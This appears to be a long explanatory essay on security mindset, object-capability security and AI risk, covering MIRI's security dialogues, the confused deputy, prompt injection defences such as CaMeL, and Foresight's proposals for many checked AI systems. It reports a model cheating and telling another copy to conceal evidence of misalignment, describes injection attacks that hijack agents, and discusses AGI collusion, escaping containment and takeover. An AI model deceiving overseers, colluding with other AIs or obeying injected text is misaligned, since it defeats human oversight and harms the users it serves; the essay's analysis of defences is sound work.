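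Computer security illustrates how a search can find hidden flaws, but it is a poor comparison for an irreversible disaster, because companies patch insecure software all the time. The space probe illustrates irreversibility better. Adler explains in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until the craft enters the atmosphere. If they have misjudged something, as seems to have happened with the Mars Polar Lander, they lose the craft. The book's argument needs both comparisons to hold for the same system, one that developers can't test under real conditions and that searches for ways around their precautions.

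Several reviewers doubted that the book had established this. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it full of examples that don't quite make sense and premises it doesn't fully explain. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, whose own critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the book offers little evidence. A comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a post about Collier's review, objected more specifically that AI will keep improving until somebody builds a superintelligence, so its builders will know things that nobody knows now. The commenter thought that without a radical break in that progress, the book's conclusion might be plausible, but couldn't see how it could be certain. Pope had likewise argued that progress was fast but smooth, and that existing alignment methods mostly carried over to new systems.

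*IABIED Book Review* defends the authors' confidence. A person can be sure of losing a lottery without knowing which number will win, and if only a tiny share of possible goals is compatible with human survival, one can be just as sure that a careless search will miss them. This argument is valid, but the confidence it supports depends on how small that share is and how careless the search is. Pope would dispute both, since developers train AIs on vast amounts of human writing and can correct the AIs' behaviour.

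Gradual progress is the best reason to expect more than one try, but it helps only if the failures of weaker systems remain visible. METR took some comfort from Sol's misbehaviour because Sol cheated fairly openly and OpenAI's monitoring caught other incidents. METR therefore expected OpenAI to also detect something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. But the incidents included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In that case, developers could build many generations of AI and learn little about the failure that mattered.

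### Lax security as a business choice

The possibility of recovery also explains why so many companies tolerate weak security. One reader of MIRI's second dialogue, who had worked for a consultancy on identity theft, asked whether tolerating it was a mistake. Identity thieves probably have most people's credit card details, but the reader had hardly heard of anyone losing more than $1,000, and banks can reimburse such losses. For a large company, fraud is a small yearly cost. Losses a hundred times larger would put it out of business, but it has little reason to expect them. The reader added that if the security experts were right about the danger, the world's financial system should be about to collapse.

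Another reader reasonably answered that many small holes are a reason to doubt one's estimate of the largest possible loss, and that peers who seem calm aren't reassuring if they have no incentive to worry. A bank has years of figures on fraud and can raise its spending when losses rise. Coral accepts a similar policy for products that can't do much harm. But that policy only works if losses are frequent enough to measure and small enough to survive, and Yudkowsky thinks losses from a superintelligence would be neither.

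### The merchant drones

If a design has to be safe because of its structure, someone must think about safety while the structure can still change. MIRI's second dialogue is mostly about a company that puts this off. Amber has invested in the trading-drone start-up, which has raised $100 million to bring its drones to countries with poor markets. Its staff intend to think about security only after they have a prototype and a small pilot, because they expect any earlier plan to turn out wrong. Coral answers that a start-up's plans always turn out wrong, and that it should write them down anyway to find out which of its beliefs are failing.

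Amber has already told the head of the project, Mr Topaz, that somebody might trick the drones into handing over money. He replied that of course nobody was going to program them to give money to just anyone. Coral takes this to mean that he has imagined only how the system will work, never how it might fail, and so lacks even ordinary paranoia.

Amber hopes to add security later, the way one might add a password to an operating system. Coral says this can't work, because the whole attack surface has to be robust. She expects security to add at least two years or 50% to a novel project's schedule, whichever is less, so a three-year project would take at least another year and a half, and a six-year project at least another two years. She calls even this very optimistic. The company also can't expect good practice to make it faster than its rivals, because any fast way of working carefully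 would be faster without the precautions.

An outside adviser wouldn't solve the problem either, because they would have to win an argument every time a safe choice was inconvenient, and would soon use up the company's goodwill. For a secure operating system, Coral would want three experienced professionals working full time with high authority, one of them a co-founder.

One reader proposed a less demanding remedy, which was to put a test version in an isolated environment and pay people to break it. Another replied that companies often refuse to pay for a bug if the person in charge, here Mr Topaz, doesn't think it's important. A third reader thought Apple's iPhone software was a counterexample to Coral's rule, because it had become far more secure than he expected even though Apple tended to put the user interface first. John Maxwell, who criticised both dialogues at length, mentioned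 PayPal, which hadn't expected to deal with fraud but succeeded largely because it became good at fighting it.

PayPal's history shows that a company can learn security after it has started. But PayPal had to survive its early losses to do so, and its history would be a poor guide for a project that could not survive its first serious failure.

### The logistic success curve

Amber asks Coral not to give up, since even raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that help tends to multiply the odds of success, and that the same help can therefore be worth a great deal or almost nothing. If *p* is the probability of success, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and help that multiplies the odds by *k* gives a new probability of

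*p*′ = *kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*).

Coral puts the odds against Mr Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. If polite advice makes his odds five times better, they are still 200,000 to 1 against, and his chance of success rises from about 0.0001% to 0.0005%. A project with a 15% chance has odds of 15 to 85. The same fivefold improvement makes them 75 to 85, a chance of about 47%. This gain of 32 percentage points is about 80,000 times as large as Mr Topaz's. A project with a 90% chance would rise only to about 98%. Plotted against the amount of help, the probability of success follows the logistic curve of the title, an S-shape that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

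Mr Topaz would need a lot of help to reach the steep part of the curve. Seven fivefold improvements would raise his chance of success to about 7%, and an eighth would raise it to about 28%. Coral therefore tells Amber to consider giving up on him and looking for a project with better fundamentals.

The arithmetic is correct, but Coral made up the starting odds, and the advice to give up depends on them. Maxwell asked whether she could make a million predictions like this one and be wrong only once. He thought somebody with a real security mindset would doubt their own model more. If Coral is 99% sure of her estimate but allows a 1% chance that Mr Topaz has a 15% chance of success, help that multiplies his odds by five raises his overall chance by about 0.32 percentage points. This is still small, but it is roughly 800 times the increase she described to Amber, and could be well worth an afternoon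 of advice.

Pope gave a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's estimates of difficulty. Yudkowsky had once assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for training AIs to produce images, hadn't worked on the first try. But their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said they had, and that it took him less than a day. A reader replied that other people might have tried similar ideas, failed and published nothing, and that Goodfellow may have been unusually good at it. One example can't settle how reliable Yudkowsky's judgement is, but it makes odds of a million to one harder to accept on his word.

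### Whether the talent is innate

Coral is also pessimistic about Mr Topaz because she believes security mindset is a rare talent, separate from general intelligence and programming ability. She says that someone who doesn't show ordinary paranoia unprompted can't do security at all. As evidence, she points to websites that require letters, numbers and punctuation in passwords. They accept "Password1!" but reject a long phrase of ordinary words that would be harder to guess. She infers that nobody at those companies, and none of their investors, knew enough to object.

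Maxwell, in comments on MIRI's first dialogue and its sequel, found the evidence thin. The exam marks in a computer security course he had recently taken formed a single hump, when two would be more likely if people either had the talent or didn't. Schneier wrote that the mindset is hard to teach, but he immediately went on to praise a course that was trying to teach it. As for the websites, checking for a punctuation mark is much easier than measuring how predictable a password is. Someone choosing at random among all strings of 6 to 20 letters and digits, about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities, could get "aaaaaaaaaa", and the website cannot detect how they chose it.

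Maxwell also suspected that ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill lie on one scale, and that most companies fail at the easy end. One of his employers hired expensive consultants after a serious data breach, then didn't take a basic step that would have prevented a repeat. At another, an engineer let an attacker in by using the standard print function on a public web page where the company required a safer one. A simple search of the code would have found the mistake. He blamed incentives, since people don't get promoted for preventing attacks.

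Maxwell's best argument is about Yudkowsky himself. If people are born with the security mindset, somebody who has it should have seen the danger of advanced AI at once, yet Yudkowsky founded an institute to speed up its arrival. So either he lacks the mindset or he acquired it. A defender of the dialogue conceded that Yudkowsky hadn't given much evidence that the skill is often untrainable, but said Yudkowsky had meant to describe his view without defending it in detail. Another reader thought Maxwell was treating one error as proof that somebody lacks the mindset, although people who have it still make errors. That reader had often tried to explain a security problem to a clever person who seemed to lack something more than knowledge.

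Another reader described a medical equipment company that decided to take security seriously. It gave the job to a development manager with no special background in security, then paid for training, consultants and trips to hacker conferences. After some years he could judge the consultants' work and hire good people. A second large company did much the same, but its security staff grew tired of having no influence over decisions and left.

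## Secure architecture: limiting what an untrusted program can do

According to Coral, most companies lack the skill to find false assumptions. Secure architecture depends less on the skill of the people who write software. Its designers assume that some programs contain undiscovered mistakes or malicious code, and they restrict what those programs can access.

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* uses the card game Solitaire to illustrate the problem. The game only needs to draw in its own window, receive the player's clicks and perhaps save a score in a file the player chooses. But on the Windows, Unix and Macintosh systems of the time, it could do anything the player's account could do. For example, it could search the player's email and sell what it found, without exploiting a bug or breaking any of the system's rules.

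Under the rule of least authority, a component gets only the permissions its present task needs. The hard part is knowing which permissions those are. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) describes the poor choices users had. They could run Solitaire as an ordinary application with all of the user's authority, or as an applet with so little that it couldn't even offer to save a score. A sandbox with a fixed list of permissions was a compromise, but whoever wrote the list had to guess what the program would need, and adding permissions later meant a stream of annoying dialog boxes. The paper argues for giving a program each permission when someone asks it to do something that requires it.

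### Two ways to store permissions

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described permissions as a grid, now usually called an access matrix. Each row stands for something that acts, each column for something it might act on, and each cell lists what the row may do to the column. A tiny example might look like this:

| | Address book | Mail server | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail program | read | send | |
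| Photo viewer | | | read, delete |

Most cells in a real system's grid are empty, so storing the whole grid would be wasteful. A system can instead store each column with its resource, as a list of who may use it. This is an access control list, and in mainstream systems it lists user accounts. Or the system can store each row with its program, as a list of the things the program may use. Lampson called an entry in such a list a capability.

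Both methods can record the same grid, but they lead to different habits. With access control lists, the system checks whose account a program is running under. A routine that somebody calls to sort a list runs under that person's account, so it has permission to delete all their files. Miller and his Foresight colleagues compare this to giving a courier the keys to your house so that he can collect a parcel, which also lets him take anything else he likes. If you hand him the parcel at the door, he gets only what he needs and knows which parcel you mean. He may still lose or damage it, but any delivery carries that risk.

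An object capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives its holder permission to use it. The holder can also pass the capability on to others.

Unix has long contained both methods, as two commands for copying a file show:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

The user's command interpreter (the shell) passes `cp` two file names, and `cp` has to find and open the files itself. Since the user might type any name, `cp` needs permission to open every file the user can. With `cat`, the shell opens the two files and gives the program direct access to them, so `cat` could do its job without any other access to the file system. In practice, both programs ran with all the user's authority. Miller and Shapiro wanted to remove the unnecessary authority and keep the way `cat` receives its files.

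### How references spread

According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a hypothetical operating system that many users' programs would share. Each computation had a list of capabilities and referred to a block of memory by the position of its entry in that list, so it couldn't even name a block that wasn't on the list.

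In the version that Miller and Shapiro set out, programs consist of objects that can affect each other only by sending messages along references. Suppose that three such objects are called Alice, Bob and Carol. Bob can get a reference to Carol in four ways:

1. Alice already has references to both and sends Bob a copy of her reference to Carol.
2. Bob creates Carol.
3. Alice creates Bob and gives him the reference as he comes into existence.
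4. Bob had the reference when the system started.

If no reference connects two groups of objects, neither group can ever reach the other, because no object has references to both that it could pass along. A security reviewer can therefore make a cautious estimate of the worst that Bob could do by following all the references that lead from him.

The reasoning fails if objects can interact without being given references to each other. In C++, a program can turn an ordinary number into a pointer, so it can reach objects that nobody introduced to it. Java prevents this, but objects can still communicate through certain shared variables. A secure language has to forbid both. Miller designed one called E. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), his doctoral thesis, extended the approach to malicious components running on malicious machines.

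### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities is a "nearly true story" that Norm Hardy published in 1988 as *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy had worked at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time and had lost its billing records about eleven years before the paper appeared.

The company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, was in a directory called SYSX. It wrote statistics on its own use to a file there called STAT. Hardy's colleagues therefore gave it a special licence to write to any file in SYSX. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. The records then disappeared in four steps:

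1. A user ran the compiler, which let users name a file to receive debugging information.
2. The user, who had somehow learned the name of the billing file, gave BILL as the name.
3. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing.
4. The operating system saw that the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX and allowed it. The compiler wrote its debugging information over the bills.

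The user had no permission to write to BILL, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on the user's behalf. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and couldn't separate the authority each had given it.

None of the obvious repairs worked. Hardy's colleagues couldn't have the compiler refuse to write in other people's directories, because users had good reasons to want output there. A ban on writing to SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to it, and that directory didn't exist when the code was written. A ban on writing to BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, and the compiler would have needed an update for each new one. The code was correct until someone gave the compiler its licence, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

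Tymshare added a command that let a program specify which of its two authorities it was using. Some programs soon needed more than two, and some permissions had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

With capabilities, whoever installs the compiler gives it a reference to STAT, which it uses to write statistics, and each user gives it a reference to the file that should receive the debugging information. A user who can't write to BILL can't give the compiler a reference that lets it write there, and typing the file's name doesn't provide one. The compiler doesn't need to check anything, because it never has to work out whose authority it is using.

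Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill most of a machine's storage. He reports that capability systems turned out smaller than their rivals, because capabilities replaced so many special mechanisms. He was by then senior architect at Key Logic and promoting its capability system, KeyKOS, so his claim about size deserves some caution. But his account of why the repairs failed doesn't depend on how well KeyKOS performed.

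### Taking permission back

People often object that capabilities are too easy to pass on and impossible to withdraw. Once Alice has given Bob a reference to Carol, Bob has it for good. Miller and Shapiro answer with a technique that David Redell described in 1974. Alice doesn't give Bob the reference to Carol. She makes two small objects that share a variable called `target`, which at first refers to Carol:

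```
make_revocable(target):
    forwarder:  pass every message on to target
    revoker:    when told to revoke, set target to nothing
    return forwarder, revoker
```

Alice gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the revoker. When Bob sends a message to the forwarder, Carol receives it and replies as usual. When Alice uses the revoker, the forwarder stops passing messages to Carol, so Bob and anyone he shared it with lose access at the same moment. Alice could also write a forwarder that lets through only requests to read, or only ten requests a day.

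This works only if Carol never gives her clients a direct reference to herself, and even then Alice can't make Bob forget what he has already read.

Miller and Shapiro use the example to distinguish permission, which is direct access to an object, from authority, which covers every effect a program can cause, including through other programs. Bob had permission to use the forwarder but never Carol. When Alice cuts him off, he keeps that permission but loses his authority over Carol. Earlier researchers had looked only at permissions and concluded that capability systems couldn't withdraw access. The same confusion could mislead a security officer who lists everyone with access to Carol, because the list would omit Bob even while he could use her through the forwarder.

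The same rules allow confinement. Somebody who buys a pocket calculator from a manufacturer they don't trust can safely enter their finances, since they can see that no wires come out of it. In software, the manufacturer can supply only code, packaged so that the customer can tell it contains no references. The customer starts the program and provides all its references, so it can't send anything back to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer offers a calculator already running on its own website, the customer can't tell what it is connected to.

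Miller and Shapiro deliberately leave out leaks that don't pass through messages. In Arbital's story of the 20-character password, the login program revealed the password through how long it took to reply, a kind of leak that an access matrix doesn't represent.

### Counting what could go wrong

The access matrix also gives a rough picture of risk. Suppose ten components each run with all the permissions of one account, which can use ten resources. The matrix then has 100 cells in which a faulty component could damage a resource. If each component gets access to only the two resources it needs, 20 cells remain. If formal verification then shows that half the components have no exploitable flaws, 10 remain.

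These counts treat all cells as equally bad. Miller and colleagues suggest imagining each row as tall as its component is likely to fail, and each column as wide as the damage from losing that resource. The total risk is then roughly the filled area:

*R* = ∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *d*ⱼ

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if component *i* can damage resource *j* and 0 if it can't, *p*ᵢ is the chance that an attacker can exploit component *i*, and *d*ⱼ is the damage from losing resource *j*.

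The value of each resource can matter more than the number of permissions granted. Suppose that one resource is a set of encryption keys worth 91 units and nine others are worth one unit each. Ten equally fallible components with access to everything put 10 × 100 = 1,000 units at risk. If each component needs the keys and one other resource, limiting it to those two cuts the number of permissions by 80%, from 100 to 20, but reduces the risk by only 8%, to 10 × 92 = 920 units. A designer would do better to find a way for most components to work without the keys.

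The cells also have to show authority, which includes indirect access, because a component without permission to use a resource may be able to get another component to use it, as Tymshare's user did. Every cell in the rows for the trusted computing base stays filled.

### The same restriction at every level

Miller and colleagues apply least authority at four levels: people in an organisation, applications that a person runs, modules in an application, and objects in a module. Organisations have restricted their staff in this way since long before computers. But when an employee, Barb, opens a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet program gets access to everything entrusted to her. If the program has an exploitable bug, an attacker can use it to email her friends and delete her files, even though Barb, her administrator and her operating system have done their jobs correctly.

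Her colleague Doug uses two experimental systems, CapDesk and Polaris. When he double-clicks a spreadsheet, he tells the program which file he wants and gives it permission to edit that file. He sees no extra dialog box, because he had to choose the file anyway. At the next level, his email program needs his address book, his encryption keys and the network, but its encryption module doesn't need the address book. Inside each module, objects get only the references that other objects send them.

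Each restriction applies to what remains after the level above, so the reductions multiply. Foresight illustrates this with a fractal made by dividing a red square into nine smaller squares, removing the middle one, and repeating both steps on each remaining square. Each level leaves 8/9 of the red from the level before, so (8/9)ⁿ is left after *n* levels. That is about 62% after four levels and 31% after ten, and it approaches zero if the process can continue forever.

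Software has a finite number of levels, though, and nobody has measured what fraction of the risk each one removes. If every level left only 20% of the risk, as in the ten-by-ten example, four levels would leave 0.16%. The remaining risk could be 62% or 0.16%, depending on that fraction. The Foresight paper says its drawings aren't remotely to scale and only illustrate a qualitative argument.

Old software also limits how far authority can be reduced. Polaris can keep a spreadsheet program away from Doug's other files, but it can't divide authority among the program's own parts, so the fractal shows an old program as a solid red square. Even the function that calculates square roots could overwrite the open spreadsheet.

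The effect can be large. Suppose that at each level one of the nine squares disappears, one turns out to be old software, and the other seven can be divided further. The old software eventually makes up

1/9 + (7/9)(1/9) + (7/9)²(1/9) + … = 1/2

of the original square. Half the risk would then remain however many levels the designers added. These proportions are invented, but they show why replacing or shrinking the old parts may be worth more than dividing the new ones more finely.

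The Foresight text applies its picture to the DarpaBrowser, a web browser written in E that ran on CapDesk. In the picture, solid red boxes of old software remain at every level. The browser's designers assumed that the component that displayed web pages might be malicious, and gave it little authority. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, paid for a security review. Miller and colleagues call the browser "actual" only as a proof of concept and not yet practical to use. CapDesk ran with all of its user's authority on a conventional operating system, so a flaw in either could have undone the protection.

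### Bugs, attacks and blame

Capabilities limit accidents and attacks in much the same way, although much of computer security treats them as separate problems. If the square-root function has no reference to a file, it can't overwrite that file, whether its author made a mistake or was working for a criminal. This weakens Pat Cahalan's objection to Schneier, because designers don't have to choose between guarding against natural failures and malicious ones when the same boundary stops both.

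Security doesn't have to be a separate job. Programmers already divide large programs into parts that know little about each other, because this makes them easier to write and repair. Miller and colleagues ask them to do this more strictly, for example by turning the advice to avoid global variables into a ban on shared variables that any part of the program can change. They report that several people who learned the method kept using it in programs where security didn't matter.

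Even so, least authority can't stop a component from misusing what it needs. The courier must have the parcel to deliver it. The Foresight text therefore separates prevention from accountability. Before anything goes wrong, a component should have as little authority as its task allows. Afterwards, the owner should be able to find out who was responsible and stop dealing with them, as a customer would with a courier who loses parcels. Lists of identities are a poor way to prevent harm, which doesn't require knowing who anyone is, but they are useful for assigning blame. The Horton technique adds a record of responsibility to a network of capabilities.

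Accountability works best when people deal with each other repeatedly and misbehaviour leaves evidence. The threat of losing future customers won't deter a courier who plans to steal one very valuable parcel and disappear, so an owner has to rely on prevention for losses like that.

### Agents that read other people's text

In an attack called prompt injection, a seller hides an instruction in a product description, and the purchasing agent described earlier can follow it. The agent is then a confused deputy, because it uses the company's authority to spend money and send email on the seller's behalf. Its situation is worse than that of Tymshare's compiler, which received file names separately from its own instructions. A language model receives both its owner's request and the seller's description as text, and nothing in the text reliably shows which parts it should obey.

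Many defences are meant to help the model distinguish the user's instructions from untrusted text. For instance, spotlighting marks the untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. These defences still depend on the model interpreting such cues correctly, which it can fail to do.

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", puts the restriction outside the model. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2025, building on a suggestion by the programmer Simon Willison to use two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes one of its successors, explains the design. Suppose that a manager asks an agent to compare the price of paper at three shops, order the cheapest and email a summary to the accounts department:

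1. A planning model reads the manager's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order.
2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. Only the interpreter can use the tools.
3. When the program needs a price from a shop's page, the interpreter gives the page to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
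4. The interpreter stores the value with a tag that records where it came from and what the program may do with it.
5. Before using a tool, the interpreter compares the tags with the security policy and can refuse.

If a shop's page contains an order to email the company's bank details to a stranger, the order may affect the quarantined model's output, but that model can't add a step to the program. Willison's two models already provide this protection, but they don't stop the shop from changing a value the program uses. If the program took the email address for the summary from one of the pages, the shop could put in its own address and receive the email. The tags are meant to prevent this by letting a policy forbid sending company data to an address that came from a shop.

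CaMeL's capabilities are tags on pieces of data, whereas Dennis and Van Horn's were references that a program held. The principle is similar: permission depends on what somebody has supplied for the task, not simply on whose account the program is using. But CaMeL can't verify that a price is true, so an order might still go to a shop that advertises paper for a dollar and delivers nothing.

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office, banking and travel tasks while reading text that may contain attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on this benchmark than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or filtering the agent's tools. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) recounts that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation. One was arguably a scoring error. The agent quoted hotel reviews word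 for word as part of its task, and the benchmark counted the attack as successful because of a phrase in those reviews.

*The LLMbda Calculus* also reports new runs of CaMeL, which blocked every attack with its policy checks on. Some attacks succeeded with the checks off, including two that the separation of the models should have prevented. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a loop that called the matching tool for each instruction in the file. The planning model never read the file, but its program let whoever had written the file control the tools.

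The reduction in completed tasks is harder to estimate. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes it as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. In the tests for *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL's task completion rate collapsed when the policy checks were on. Both accounts may be right about their own tests, because results depend on the choice of model and on the policy, and a policy strict enough to stop every attack can also block legitimate work that depends on what the agent has read. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, partly because its planning model has to write a whole program where an ordinary agent would choose a tool. All these comparisons come from researchers who were presenting their own systems.

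Several of those systems keep CaMeL's basic idea. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way of describing the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it and confirm that required steps will eventually happen. *ToolFence* gives agents finer-grained permissions for their tools. *The LLMbda Calculus* introduces RANDORI and reports that it achieved near-perfect security while completing as many tasks as an undefended agent. If other groups can reproduce this, most of the trade-off in CaMeL would be a flaw in its design rather than a requirement for security.

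*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents. CaMeL's protection depends on the planning model seeing only trusted text. The paper describes an email agent whose planning model reads an injected instruction directly, which lets an attacker change the agent's actions and extract private information. When one agent sends a request to another, someone has to decide whether to treat the request as trusted, because the sender may have just read a stranger's email.

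The other successful injection in CaMeL's evaluation is probably beyond any of these systems. A user told the agent to make a payment according to a document, and an attacker had written the instructions in it. The agent had permission to pay and was following its user's order, so to refuse, it would have needed to understand that the user didn't want to pay this particular bill. Such cases were outside the attacks CaMeL was meant to stop. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that the few failures left in four independent systems were of the same kinds, and took this as a limit of all defences that track where information comes from.

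## Foresight's case for many AI systems on secure foundations

With capabilities, the owner of a computer can run programs that nobody trusts. Peterson and colleagues hoped for something similar on the scale of a whole civilisation, so that people could live alongside AI systems whose goals nobody had managed to get right. They offered their 2017 proposals as options to discuss, not as a finished policy, but the proposals fit together as an argument:

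1. Civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of many people, organisations and programs with different ends.
2. It serves human interests tolerably well, because most dealings within it are voluntary.
3. Nobody could design a single goal that would clearly serve people better, and the world wouldn't adopt one anyway.
4. Anyone able to give the first AGI a good goal could instead stop it from taking over, and spread the technology among many owners.
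5. Many AI systems with different goals can keep one another in check, but only if none of them can subvert the software that enforces the rules between them.
6. Secure computing therefore has to come first.

### Civilisation as a superintelligence

Calling civilisation a superintelligence depends on a broad definition of intelligence. In 1988 Miller and Drexler imagined passing problems and rewards through a window into a box. A box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy and do little else. A box with a clever person in it can solve many more problems, and one containing an entire industrial civilisation can solve far more still. By this measure, civilisation is more intelligent than any of its members, and large institutions are superintelligences too. Peterson and colleagues conclude that civilisation has already survived a test against several such institutions.

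They admit that institutions lack some features people expect of a superintelligence, such as working faster than humans on tasks that can't be divided. A difference that matters more for their argument is that governments and companies act through people, who can refuse an order, leak it or resign. An AGI might not need anyone's cooperation, so the fact that civilisation has survived large institutions is only weak evidence that it would survive AGIs.

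The claim that civilisation serves human interests comes from economics. A change is Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Writing *u*ᵢ for how well off person *i* is, this means that

*u*ᵢ(after) ≥ *u*ᵢ(before) for every *i*, and *u*ᵢ(after) > *u*ᵢ(before) for at least one.

People agree to a deal only if they expect to gain from it, so a world of voluntary deals tends to move in such directions. Peterson and colleagues say it does so imperfectly. One reason is that the condition covers everyone, while a deal needs the consent only of those who make it. For example, a factory's owners and customers can both gain from a sale while the factory poisons a river that other people use.

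In this picture, civilisation has no overall goal, and Peterson and colleagues think its safety depends on not having one. Giving an AGI the right goal, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky hoped to do, would mean settling what people want, or what they would want if they were wiser. Philosophers have disagreed about this for thousands of years, and AGI may well arrive before they agree. Peterson and colleagues compare the search for a perfect goal to the old question of who should rule, and say political philosophy advanced when people began to ask whether there had to be a single ruler.

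They developed these ideas in *Gaming the Future*, a book first published on Substack. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a blog post written mostly in reply to the book, disputes its suggestion that an AI with one goal would repeat the failures of Soviet central planning. The blogger argues that a company that pays its staff in shares comes close to having a single goal, yet may plan less centrally than others because it trusts its employees more. The blogger also objects to the book's demand that people prevent any takeover "at all costs". He or she would much prefer a world dictator with Vladimir Putin's goals to human extinction.

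The blogger thinks Yudkowsky and Foresight probably agree that trying to create a benevolent dictator is enormously risky, but they disagree about the alternatives. Foresight worries about inequalities of power within human societies. Yudkowsky worries about a gap more like the one between humans and chimpanzees, where a better balance of power among humans does little for the chimpanzees.

### Six ways to align a decision

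Peterson and colleagues don't expect least authority to keep AI systems in check by itself. They borrow a scheme called decision alignment from a 2016 talk by Miller and Bill Tulloh. It starts from the economist's *principal*, who makes a request, and *agent*, who carries it out. The principal might be a shareholder, a programmer or a piece of software, and has six techniques for bringing the agent's decisions into line with the request. The examples here apply them to the company whose AI agent buys its supplies:

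| Technique | Related term | What the company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Select the agent | admission control | Choose a model with a good record in similar work |
| Inspect its internals | static analysis | Examine its code before using it |
| Allow actions | least authority | Let it draw on one account, up to a limit |
| Explain the request | abstraction design | State the quality and delivery date it needs |
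| Reward cooperation | incentives | Pay the agent's supplier only for orders that arrive |
| Monitor effects | reputation feedback | Compare deliveries with invoices, and drop an agent that cheats |

Each technique can make up for a weakness in another. A spending limit applies equally to every misuse of the money, but an agent that profits from overpaying is more dangerous than one that makes mistakes, because it will keep looking for ways to overpay. The company can deal with this by changing what the agent gains from overpaying.

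Peterson and colleagues expect such combinations to be very strong even though each part is breakable. Coral's objection to hiding seven keys in seven places applies here. Suppose each technique fails to stop a harmful act 20% of the time. If the failures were independent, all six would fail together 0.0064% of the time (0.2⁶). But an AI that can hide its intentions might defeat selection, inspection and monitoring at once. If those three always failed together, the figure would be 0.16% (0.2⁴), 25 times as high.

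They also say the approach doesn't depend on how intelligent the agent is. That may be true of a formally secure limit on what the agent can do, but it seems unlikely to be true of inspection or monitoring, where somebody has to understand what they see.

### Constitutions that avoid the worst

Peterson and colleagues use the constitution of the United States as a working example. Its framers had to design an institution more powerful than any person, out of people who would often want to misuse it. They mainly tried to prevent tyranny by dividing power among bodies that would obstruct each other, rather than trying to write down everyone's interests and maximise them. Peterson and colleagues call this "depessimizing", as opposed to optimising. The resulting gridlock slows government, but they think the tradeoff is worthwhile. They mention the Swiss and British constitutions as further successes.

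*Welcome New Players*, the AI chapter of the Foresight Institute's book, extends the comparison to least authority, since the American constitution gave each official only the power needed for the job. On this reading, the framers used two of the methods that Foresight recommends for AI.

Peterson and colleagues concede that AI is a harder case, because the framers knew a lot about human nature and the history of governments. They still find it extraordinary that the constitution kept most of its integrity for 150 years. However, it protected slavery for about half of that time. The checks that powerful people had on one another did little for people without power, and humans might one day be in that position among AIs.

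### Restraining the first system

Peterson and colleagues reply to Bostrom that if people can shape the first AGI well enough to make it serve human interests, they can also shape it so that it doesn't take over, and then release the breakthrough to many parties at once. Keeping a system from seizing power does look like the easier task, since it doesn't require specifying what a good future would contain.

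But this doesn't show that people can do either. An AGI has to stay within the limit even when breaking it would help with its work, and Arbital's off-switch examples show how hard that is. Yudkowsky suggested building a less ambitious "Task AI" but still called it "insanely difficult". Peterson and colleagues quote him, agree, and take the difficulty as a reason to avoid his approach. It counts against theirs too, because they need the first AGI to be controllable in much the same way. Releasing many copies wouldn't help if the limit didn't work, since every copy would have the same fault.

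Their best answer is Drexler's proposal to apply machine intelligence to particular fields without building a single general agent, at least until somebody has solved AI safety. No one would then need to restrain an AGI, as long as everyone able to build one held off.

Whoever is ahead must also be willing to give up the lead. Peterson and colleagues discuss this problem in nanotechnology, where engineers could design a shared defence long before anyone could build it. Even if every country wanted peace, each might fear that another would build it first and attack, and so have a reason to strike first. Peterson and colleagues "see no simple answer" to this. The Foresight Institute chapter applies the same reasoning to AI. A government that believes a rival's AGI is about to take over the world has a reason to attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, even if it is wrong.

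This is a strong argument against racing to build a single dominant AGI. It also applies to Foresight's own plan, because somebody will be ahead until several parties have comparable systems.

Bostrom raised the further difficulty that an AGI on secure hardware, with only a text interface to the outside world, might persuade its handlers to let it out. Peterson and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt that people are that gullible. They suggest that experiments with weaker systems could help measure how gullible people are.

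### Collusion

According to *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, Yudkowsky expects that if many AGIs did exist, they would cooperate so well that humans would in effect face a single AGI. In the ideal case, they would read each other's code and negotiate terms that gave each at least as much of what it wants as it could get by fighting. They would then adopt a shared goal that reflected the bargain. Humans could be left out of this process even if every step were voluntary and the AGIs had checks and balances among themselves.

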